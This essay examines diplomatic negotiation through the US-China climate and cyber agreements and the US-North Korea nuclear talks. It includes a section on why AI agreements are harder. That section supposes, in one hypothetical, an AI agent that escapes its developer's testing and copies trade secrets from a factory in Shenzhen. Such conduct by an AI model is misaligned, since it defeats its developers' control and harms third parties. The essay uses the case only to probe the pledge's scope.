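The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the agreement "the most one-sided deal since Manhattan sold for $24", because China could go on increasing its emissions for 16 years. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse replied that China could not wait until New Year's Eve in 2029 and then build the 1,000 gigawatts needed for its energy target overnight. A better objection is that the deal may have changed little, since China had already chosen both numbers. Part of the answer is that other developing countries would find it harder to refuse targets in Paris after China had accepted one.

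The negotiation also settled more than the time and place of an announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander think nothing else was negotiable in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In 2014 China published a goal it had hesitated to make public, and Stern says each side had to be "adequately comfortable" with the other's target before its president would join the announcement. Because either government could refuse to appear with the other, each had some influence over what the other promised.

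### What happened to the climate promises

The two presidents issued another joint statement on climate in September 2015, and nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement that December. Stern says he was still negotiating hard with the Chinese two days before the conference ended, but by then both sides knew they had to finish.

The US commitment depended on who was president. Goodell quotes the political scientist David Victor, who wondered in 2014 whether the deal was an Obama climate agreement or a US one. Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and his administration rolled back the power station rules. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)*, Stern says the power industry met the goal of those rules anyway, because the economy was already moving in that direction. That is a better result than the withdrawal suggests, but it covers only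 one industry, not the whole national target.

Wang and Bland, in *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*, report that Chinese negotiators still cited the American withdrawal as a cautionary tale when Kerry visited in 2021 and 2023. In 2022 China suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. Officials had prepared the 2014 announcement about as well as anyone could, but that did not keep their later talks from being tied to other disputes.

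### A threat before a state visit

The two governments set up a working group on cybersecurity in 2013. The events that led to the hacking agreement began in May 2014, when the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing from American companies. It was the first time the department had charged foreign government personnel with this kind of hacking. China denied the charges and suspended the working group.

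In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking. Xi was due to make his first state visit to Washington in September. In late August Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, went to Beijing and threatened sanctions against at least 25 Chinese companies, according to unnamed sources in *U.S. threat of sanctions against Chinese firms leads to cybersecurity agreement* (2015). The plan soon leaked to the American press.

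GigaLaw's *Obama Administration Debates Cyberwarfare Sanctions Against China* (2015) reports that some of Obama's officials wanted to impose the sanctions at once and risk a quarrel before Xi arrived, while others wanted to use the threat of sanctions to get concessions from China. China responded quickly to the threat by sending Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of domestic security, to Washington as Xi's special envoy from 9 to 12 September.

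Meng brought senior officials from the ministries of public security, state security and justice and from the internet regulator, according to The Diplomat's *US, China Hold Cyber Talks Before Xi's Visit* (2015). The Ministry of State Security runs much of China's foreign espionage, so Meng could make commitments on behalf of people whose conduct was in dispute. The published list does not include anyone from the army, although the five officers the United States had indicted belonged to it.

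Fortune (2015), citing an anonymous official in The Washington Post, reported that on the last night the two sides met until morning and reached "substantial agreement" on several issues. The White House then decided not to impose sanctions before the visit. Obama kept up the pressure in public, calling the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" on 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. He and Xi announced the agreement nine days later.

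Washington had not made the pledge a precondition for Xi's visit. Xi had already been invited, and Obama threatened to sanction Chinese companies just before a visit that Xi wanted to go smoothly, rather than to withdraw the invitation. This threat was more credible than Gorbachev's refusal to set a summit date in October 1987, which failed because Gorbachev needed the meeting himself. Obama could impose sanctions and still receive Xi, though the visit might have gone badly.

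The form of the pledge also made it easier for China to give way. It applied to both governments, and because China denied stealing trade secrets, Xi could agree to it without admitting anything. *China, US gradually move to manage cyber dispute* (Chen, 2015), published in China Daily, described Meng's trip as an effort by both countries to keep the issue from spoiling their relationship, without having to present a Chinese concession.

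### The exact promise

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit says that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but it applies only to theft intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

The pledge did not forbid either government from breaking into the other's ministries, stealing military plans, or stealing from private companies for reasons of national security. Suppose that Chinese hackers copy the design of a navigation system from an American manufacturer. China has kept its promise if they pass the design to the air force for use in missiles, but may have broken it if a state-owned aircraft maker uses the same files to win customers. An American investigator who finds the break-in would see the same evidence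 in both cases.

The word "knowingly" creates another difficulty. In The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors*, an analyst explains that hacking groups often work through contractors, which makes the government's role hard to trace. An official who buys stolen files without asking where they came from could say he did not knowingly support the theft.

The provisions for carrying out the agreement were more precise. Each side promised timely answers to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and agreed to help reduce such activity from its own territory. Ministers would meet twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, to review how quickly and how well each side had answered. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security would lead the American side, and the Chinese side would include the ministries whose officials had come with Meng.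 The agreement also created a hotline for disputes over these requests and a separate group of senior experts to discuss rules for state behavior online.

The ministers' dialogue met on schedule in December 2015 and twice more in 2016. The agreement had already specified the dialogue's participants, schedule and topics, which the 2026 incident channel does not yet have.

### Counting the intrusions

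The American security company FireEye published the most detailed evidence on compliance in *Redline Drawn* (2016). It examined 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests, and counted a compromise each time one of them entered a victim's network. The data came from breaches FireEye had investigated for clients, networks it monitored, and its own detection systems. FireEye found 262 compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in American networks.

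Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives figures for three months.

| Month | Compromises | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 | The month before the US indictments |
| July 2015 | 40 | The month before Rice's reported threat |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Eight months after the pledge |

The pledge cannot have started this decline, because the count had already fallen by more than 40 percent before Rice went to Beijing. It then fell almost 90 percent from that lower level in ten months. FireEye noticed a drop shortly before Xi's visit and thought somebody might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. The threat and the pledge could therefore have sped up a decline already under way.

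FireEye's monthly graph counts every compromise active in that month, so an intrusion that lasted six months is counted six times. This is probably why a single month could exceed 70 when the total for over three years was 262. The monthly count would fall if hackers stayed in networks for less time, even if they broke in just as often. The figure for May 2016 is also likely to be too low, because FireEye published in June and companies often discover intrusions months later. FireEye could also see only what happened to its own clients and in the systems it watched.

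FireEye gave several reasons for the decline. Xi was centralizing control of military hacking and stopping officers from using state resources for private business. Security companies had exposed Chinese groups in 2013, and the US government had begun to indict people and threaten sanctions. The decline began around the time of the May 2014 indictments, but Xi had taken charge of a new leading group on internet security that February, so the dates do not show whether his changes or the outside pressure mattered more.

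The finding is somewhat more credible because it was bad for FireEye's business. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reports that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's explanation of the decline in Chinese hacking.

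The hacking continued. FireEye found 13 Chinese groups that had broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the autumn of 2015. One group had collected files from an American technology company on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor firms, though FireEye did not see them take anything. Some Chinese hackers also seem to have turned to other countries. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky told Reuters about a flurry of spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea (*Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, 2016).

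### Did the pledge work for a time?

*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (Reuters, 2016) reported in June 2016 that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. But in November 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to steal commercial secrets by hacking. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men who had allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security and reached dozens of companies by first breaking into the firms that managed those companies' computer systems. American officials said this violated Xi's 2015 commitment, and China denied it.

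According to the indictment, the campaign against these service firms began around 2014. If that is right, some commercial theft continued through the months when FireEye's count was lowest, and a method that was harder to detect may explain part of the apparent improvement. The Ministry of State Security had also taken part in the dialogue that was supposed to handle such complaints.

This record supports most of Kimmel's judgement that the pledge was short-lived and unenforceable, since no neutral body could rule on a hacker's intent. But an unenforceable text can still influence behaviour while one side fears the consequences of cheating. American companies very probably suffered fewer Chinese intrusions for a year or two. The threat of sanctions and Xi's reforms, which had begun before the pledge, deserve at least as much credit for this as the wording.

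The threat of sanctions was also strongest before Xi's visit, when Beijing did not want them to disrupt it. Washington could still impose sanctions afterward, but Beijing no longer had a date by which it needed to avoid them. The twice-yearly meetings gave officials new deadlines, but a complaint to a group of ministers put much less pressure on Beijing than the prospect of sanctions in the week of a state dinner.

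### Why AI is a harder subject

The American government said it did not steal trade secrets to help its companies, so in 2015 it was promising to continue an existing policy. Both governments also announced climate goals they wanted for their own reasons. Some AI commitments would be similar, such as a promise to test whether models can help someone make biological weapons. But a limit on how capable a model may become, or on using it to find weaknesses in foreign networks, would require a government to give up something it values and that its rival might secretly keep.

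Breaches of an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. A hacker who steals from an American company leaves traces in its network, so the victim can collect evidence without China's cooperation, but a Chinese laboratory that trained a forbidden model would leave no such traces in the United States. Climate targets have units that both sides understand, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas R Street points out that the number of parameters in an AI model (the values adjusted during training) indicates little about what the model can do.

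The 2015 pledge covers only what governments do or knowingly support. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and copies trade secrets from a factory in Shenzhen. If no official ordered this and the company did not intend it, the United States would have kept its promise. The less famous part of the agreement, about answering requests for help and stopping harmful activity from one's own territory, is a better model for such a case. Even that part covers "malicious" activity, which might not include an accident.

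Open-source models make government promises even weaker because, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, anyone who downloads one can alter it without the developer's knowledge. Beijing could promise in good faith to control its companies and still be unable to control copies of the models they have published.

A hotline between governments helps only if both sides use it. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 Chinese spy balloon crisis, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on an emergency hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. With AI, the officials on both ends may also know less than the engineers. Kimmel therefore wants Washington to seek public comments from AI companies and researchers before the talks, as it did for the Board of Trade, and to ask what early signs of danger they see in the newest open models.

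## The United States and North Korea, 2009 to 2019

The United States tried both orders in its dispute with North Korea over nuclear weapons. Barack Obama wanted North Korea to take steps on its weapons before serious talks began, and he left the talks to officials. Donald Trump agreed to meet Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, before officials had negotiated anything. Neither president got North Korea to give up any of its nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because by Trump's time North Korea had much better weapons and faced much heavier sanctions.

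### Strategic patience

In his inaugural address in January 2009, Obama promised to extend a hand to dictatorships that would "unclench" their fists. In April North Korea launched a long-range rocket. After the UN Security Council condemned the launch, the North Korean government expelled international monitors and left the Six-Party Talks, in which it had negotiated with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea since 2003. In May it carried out its second nuclear test.

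The American envoy Stephen Bosworth visited Pyongyang that December. Afterwards he repeated a remark by Hillary Clinton that this might be a time for "a bit of strategic patience", according to a transcript on the news site Scoop. The phrase became the usual name for Obama's policy, which the Congressional Research Service (2015) describes as pressuring North Korea while insisting that it return to the six-nation talks.

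In March 2010 a South Korean warship sank, killing 46 sailors, and an international investigation blamed a North Korean submarine. In November North Korean artillery killed four people on a South Korean island. Washington now also required North Korea to change its behaviour towards the South before international talks could start. Obama had by then dropped the demand that Iran stop enriching uranium before talks, so he was not applying a general rule about preconditions.

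Bosworth's successor, Glyn Davies, defended the policy in 2013 at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea* (2013). He said the United States would not hold "talks for the sake of talks" or compensate North Korea merely for returning to them. His concern was reasonable, because North Korean officials often wanted a concession just for attending.

But while Washington waited, North Korea restored the plutonium plants it had disabled under an earlier agreement and built a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. *Can Washington and Seoul Try Dealing With Pyongyang For a Change?* criticized Obama for holding only one high-level meeting with North Korea in his first 21 months, no more than George W. Bush had. It argued that sanctions and isolation had not made Pyongyang relent.

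### Two statements on Leap Day

In practice, Obama's officials started talking before North Korea had met their conditions. They held three rounds of talks with North Korean officials between July 2011 and February 2012. Kim Jong Un succeeded his father between the second and third rounds. The aim was to agree on what North Korea would do before the Six-Party Talks could resume. American officials called these measures "pre-steps".

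On 29 February 2012, each government announced the results in its own words. The State Department's *US Statement on US-DPRK Bilateral Discussions* (2012) said that North Korea would suspend long-range missile launches, nuclear tests and nuclear activities at Yongbyon, and let inspectors return there. The United States would complete arrangements to send 240,000 tons of food aid.

In *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis traced the problem to the lack of a common text, which the delegations had not drafted despite talking in Beijing for more than eight hours over two days. In its own statement, North Korea promised to stop enriching uranium at Yongbyon but did not mention the reactor there, which can produce plutonium. It also said that the suspension would last only "while productive dialogues continue". Reporters immediately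 noticed the differences from the US statement and questioned the State Department's spokesperson, Victoria Nuland. She said the reactor was the only omission, but admitted that she did not have the North Korean statement in front of her.

Neither statement specified whether a rocket carrying a satellite counted as a long-range missile, although the two use much of the same technology. Sixteen days later, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. Davies said he had made it "abundantly clear" in the negotiations that a satellite launch would end the deal. North Korea said it had told the Americans in all three rounds that the deal did not cover satellites. Lewis pointed out that Davies could have told the North Koreans his position without them agreeing to it.

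The North Korean negotiator, Kim Gye Gwan, wrote to Davies asking for a meeting to explain the launch, but the administration refused, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). Washington suspended its side of the deal. The rocket exploded soon after take-off on 13 April, but the Security Council still condemned the launch. North Korea then said the understanding no longer bound it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Tough UN Presidential Statement and North Korea’s Defiant Response*.

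Snyder (2012) told Congress that the American statement should have publicly opposed satellite launches. Better still, Davies could have insisted on a joint text with a sentence about satellites. North Korea would probably have refused, leaving no deal to announce. That would have spared Obama an embarrassment but would not have stopped the launch.

The Leap Day deal was a poor example of agreement first, because officials announced a result before they had agreed on it, even though they were under no pressure from an upcoming summit.

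### Counting the tests

The table adds up the launches listed in CSIS's *North Korea Missile Launches* (2023), a database from a Washington think tank. It counts each missile or space rocket, including failures and cruise missiles.

| Year | Missiles and rockets launched | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 15 | 1 |
| 2010 and 2011 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 4 | 0 |
| 2013 | 8 | 1 |
| 2014 | 17 | 0 |
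| 2015 | 18 | 0 |
| 2016 | 21 | 2 |
| 2017 | 24 | 1 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 20 | 0 |

From its failed satellite launch in April 2012 to the end of November 2017, North Korea launched 90 missiles and rockets. It carried out nuclear tests on 12 February 2013, 6 January 2016, 9 September 2016 and 3 September 2017. CSIS estimates the yield of the first at 6 to 9 kilotons and the last at 100 to 140 kilotons. North Korea also tested three intercontinental-range missiles in 2017, on 4 July, 28 July and 28 November.

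These figures show that North Korea used the years without negotiations to develop a much more dangerous arsenal, so any later agreement would have to deal with more weapons. They do not show that strategic patience caused the tests. The worst year, 2017, came under Trump, who added sanctions and threatened military action. Years with few tests were not necessarily calm either, since North Korea launched nothing in 2010 but attacked South Korea twice.

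### Singapore, June 2018

The threats that the United States and North Korea exchanged in 2017 frightened people in Washington as well as in Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Negotiations with North Korea* (2023) cites a report that Defense Secretary James Mattis repeatedly visited a chapel in the National Cathedral to seek the inner peace he would need to lead the country in a war with North Korea.

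Kim changed course on 1 January 2018 by accepting an invitation to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. In early March, he told South Korean envoys that he would suspend nuclear and missile tests if talks with the United States resumed. The envoys also said he understood that American and South Korean forces would continue their routine joint exercises. In Washington, they passed on Kim's invitation to meet, and Trump unexpectedly accepted it.

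Trump had not demanded a concession in exchange for the meeting, though Kim had offered one. North Korean diplomats had told Americans for years that anything was possible if the two leaders agreed. Stephen Biegun, who became Trump's envoy for North Korea, later said that the president had tested this claim.

Mike Pompeo, first as CIA director and then as secretary of state, met Kim twice before the summit. But officials had not settled what "denuclearization" meant, who would act first, or how anyone would check. On 12 June Trump and Kim met for a day and signed a short text, the White House's *Joint Statement* (2018). Trump promised security guarantees, and the statement made four commitments:

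- The two countries would establish new relations.
- They would work for a lasting peace on the Korean Peninsula.
- North Korea would "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula".
- They would recover the remains of American soldiers missing from the Korean War.

The third point could cover very different things. Trump's officials said it included chemical and biological weapons, but it is unclear whether Kim agreed. North Korea could also argue that a promise about the whole peninsula required the United States to stop protecting South Korea with US nuclear weapons. The statement had no timetable and did not mention missiles.

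After the meeting, Trump told reporters that he would suspend the large annual exercises with South Korea. John Bolton, then his national security adviser, wrote that Kim had asked for this and that Trump agreed without consulting his advisers or the Pentagon. The announcement reportedly surprised South Korea and American commanders.

Kim offered less that was new. He had already stopped testing, and had said in April that North Korea no longer needed tests because its nuclear force had succeeded. In July North Korea handed over 55 cases of remains. Either leader could reverse his main concession, Trump by restarting the exercises and Kim by testing another missile.

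### Negotiators without a mandate

In the months after Singapore, North Korea waited for American steps on relations and peace, the first two points in the statement, while the United States waited for North Korea to start disarming. Trump and Kim exchanged friendly letters, but their officials held no publicly known working-level talks on denuclearization until January 2019. *Is Trump on Path to 'Strategic Patience' on North Korea?* (Lee, 2018) reported that North Korea abruptly cancelled a meeting with Pompeo in early November.

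Biegun then tried to finish preparations before a second summit. In a speech at Stanford University, he said he wanted concrete deliverables and a roadmap for further negotiations, according to the United States Institute of Peace. He also offered to negotiate on peace and nuclear weapons at the same time, whereas earlier American governments had wanted nuclear steps first. He travelled to Pyongyang in early February, but The Korea Times' *US, North Korea yet to narrow differences on denuclearization* (2019) reported on his return that the two sides had not yet moved closer on the main issue.

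The teams spent most of another week together in Hanoi before their leaders arrived. Biegun said in *Negotiating With North Korea* (Arms Control Today, 2021) that the North Koreans had "absolutely no authority" to discuss denuclearization. They had some creative ideas about contacts between the two peoples. On nuclear weapons, they said only that Kim would bring Trump a "big present", which they would not describe, and that the United States had to agree in advance to lift all sanctions.

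Biegun's delegation included nuclear scientists, missile experts and sanctions specialists, but he never saw a scientist or a military officer on the North Korean side. At Reykjavik, by contrast, Gorbachev had sent the chief of the Soviet General Staff to the overnight talks, and the Soviet position could change before morning.

Biegun had an obvious reason to blame his counterparts. The Congressional Research Service broadly supports his account, but it also blames Trump. North Korean diplomats can seldom commit to anything without asking their leader, and they often seemed to be waiting for Kim to deal with Trump directly. Trump weakened his own diplomats by ignoring positions they had taken and by announcing summits before working-level talks had started.

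The approaching summit gave Kim a reason to deny his negotiator a mandate. If the negotiator had offered Biegun the closure of Yongbyon on Monday, Biegun would have accepted it as a starting point and asked for more, leaving Kim with less to offer Trump on Thursday. Biegun suspected that the North Koreans thought Trump was desperate for a deal and were saving the nuclear question for him.

In 2012, with no summit planned, North Korean officials had talked with Davies about halting enrichment at Yongbyon, so they could evidently negotiate about nuclear activities when their leader allowed it.

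### Hanoi, February 2019

Trump and Kim met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February. North Korea offered to shut down the plants at Yongbyon that made material for bombs, and to let American technicians watch. In return it wanted relief from UN sanctions imposed from 2016 onwards, which restricted its exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and its imports of oil.

The two governments later disagreed about how much sanctions relief North Korea had asked for. Its foreign minister said it wanted only part of the sanctions lifted, while Biegun said it was really asking for all of them. The dispute was partly about how to measure the request. The request was partial in that it would have left the older sanctions on arms, luxury goods and items with military uses in place. But the UN resolutions of 2016 and 2017 had banned more than 75 percent of North Korea's exports, so lifting their economic restrictions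 would have removed most of the pressure.

Yongbyon was also only part of the nuclear programme. American intelligence agencies believed that North Korea was enriching uranium elsewhere. If Kim had closed only Yongbyon, he could have continued producing bomb material and kept all his finished weapons while selling coal again. Biegun thought that accepting this offer would have meant accepting North Korea as a nuclear-armed state.

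The Americans wanted North Korea to disclose its other enrichment sites, freeze its programmes and accept complete denuclearization as the end point. Trump also gave Kim a paper, in Korean and English, that called on him to transfer his nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States. Wroughton and Brunnstrom (2019) reported in *With a piece of paper, Trump called on Kim to hand over* that Trump himself had never before explicitly defined what he meant by denuclearization, which Kim had promised to work towards eight months earlier.

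According to Bolton, Trump suggested reducing the sanctions by a percentage, but Kim refused. Bolton had opposed the State Department's approach and had spent the briefings before the summit persuading Trump that he could walk away. The talks ended without an agreement, although Kim said he would continue his pause in nuclear and missile tests and Trump said he would keep the large exercises suspended.

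Pompeo and other American officials said the two sides had made progress on other subjects, apparently including liaison offices in each other's capitals, a declaration of peace and the search for missing soldiers. The two sides completed none of this, partly because Washington had decided that these subjects could move forward only alongside the nuclear talks. The officials' week of preparation therefore produced nothing for the leaders to announce.

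### Stockholm, October 2019

The American position seemed to harden after Hanoi. In March, Biegun said sanctions relief would come only after complete denuclearization (Axios, *Trump envoy says it's all or nothing on North Korea's nukes*, 2019). In his 2021 interview he remembered a more flexible policy, in which the United States would have lifted sanctions as fast as North Korea met its expectations, but a North Korean official listening in March could not have known that.

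North Korea resumed short-range missile tests on 4 May. Trump and Kim met again in June for about an hour on the border between the two Koreas. Officials finally met in Stockholm on 5 October, three days after North Korea had test-fired a missile from underwater.

The talks lasted one day. The North Korean negotiator, Kim Myong Gil, said they broke down "entirely because the U.S. has not discarded its old stance and attitude". The State Department called the discussions good and said it hoped to build on them in two weeks, according to PBS's *North Korea decries breakdown of talks US says were good*. Two days later, Kim Myong Gil called the talks "very bad and sickening", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korean negotiator says future talks depend on US proposals* (2019). Officials did not meet for another round.

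Biegun was still looking for a North Korean negotiator with authority. At a Senate hearing that November, he said he needed to negotiate with Choe Son Hui, North Korea's first vice foreign minister, and that Kim had to give her the power to do so, according to Bloomberg's *U.S.’s North Korea Envoy Says Kim Isn’t Giving Negotiators Power*.

### Prestige for nothing, or a chance cut short?

Critics say Trump gave Kim the prestige of a meeting and got nothing in return. No sitting American president had met a North Korean leader before Singapore. Biegun, who defends the summits, had "very good reason to believe" that the North Koreans thought they had gained the status they wanted without making any commitment they would have to carry out. The Congressional Research Service found no discernible concrete benefit from suspending the exercises. It also says that China and Russia enforced sanctions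 less strictly after the summits.

Talks between officials had a somewhat better record. Of five sets of nuclear and missile negotiations since the early 1990s, only the Agreed Framework of 1994 and the Six-Party Talks reduced North Korea's existing capabilities. Officials negotiated both, although former president Jimmy Carter had worked out the outline of the first with Kim's grandfather. Both agreements later collapsed.

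Trump's summits with Kim had some value. North Korea launched no missiles between 28 November 2017 and 4 May 2019, and CSIS records no further intercontinental missile test until March 2022. Fear of war also eased. But the pause in launches had begun more than three months before Trump accepted Kim's invitation, so the summits at most helped to prolong it. North Korea's weapons programmes continued throughout.

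Joel Wit takes a more hopeful view in *Fallout*, a history of American policy that draws on more than 300 interviews, arguing that Trump and Kim came close to an agreement. The Washington Times (2026) quotes his judgement that Kim was "more than ready to tackle denuclearization" when he met Pompeo and Biegun in Pyongyang. Its reviewer disagrees, arguing that Kim was never going to give up his nuclear programme. In another review, Sino-NK's *North Korea's Place on the Chessboard* (2026) draws a wider point from the book, that no American administration found a coherent and consistent strategy.

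A smaller deal seems to have been possible. Kim offered Yongbyon, and Trump was willing to discuss reducing the sanctions by a percentage. Officials with authority to negotiate could have spent weeks working out how much relief Yongbyon was worth and whether to add a second site. The leaders had two days, and each began with a demand that the other could not accept.

But the leaders had eight months between Singapore and Hanoi, and Kim did not let his officials use that time to negotiate about nuclear weapons. Trump could have refused to set a date for Hanoi until they did. That might have produced a draft, or it might have ended the talks sooner. The second outcome is quite plausible, given that the Stockholm talks failed when officials met without a summit scheduled.

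The two sides disagreed about the goal of the talks, and neither order could have overcome that. Obama and Trump both required North Korea to eventually give up all its nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2023 that Kim saw those weapons as the ultimate guarantee of his rule and had no intention of abandoning them. Sanctions relief was a poor substitute, because a later American president could restore the sanctions after Kim gave up his weapons.

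A lasting freeze might have been achievable in either order, since North Korea announced one in 2012 and stopped its nuclear and long-range missile tests for several years after 2017. The United States would have had to tolerate the existing weapons in the meantime, and many American officials feared this would encourage other countries to build their own. Joe Biden's administration later offered unconditional talks between officials, but North Korea had largely ignored the offer by the end of 2023.
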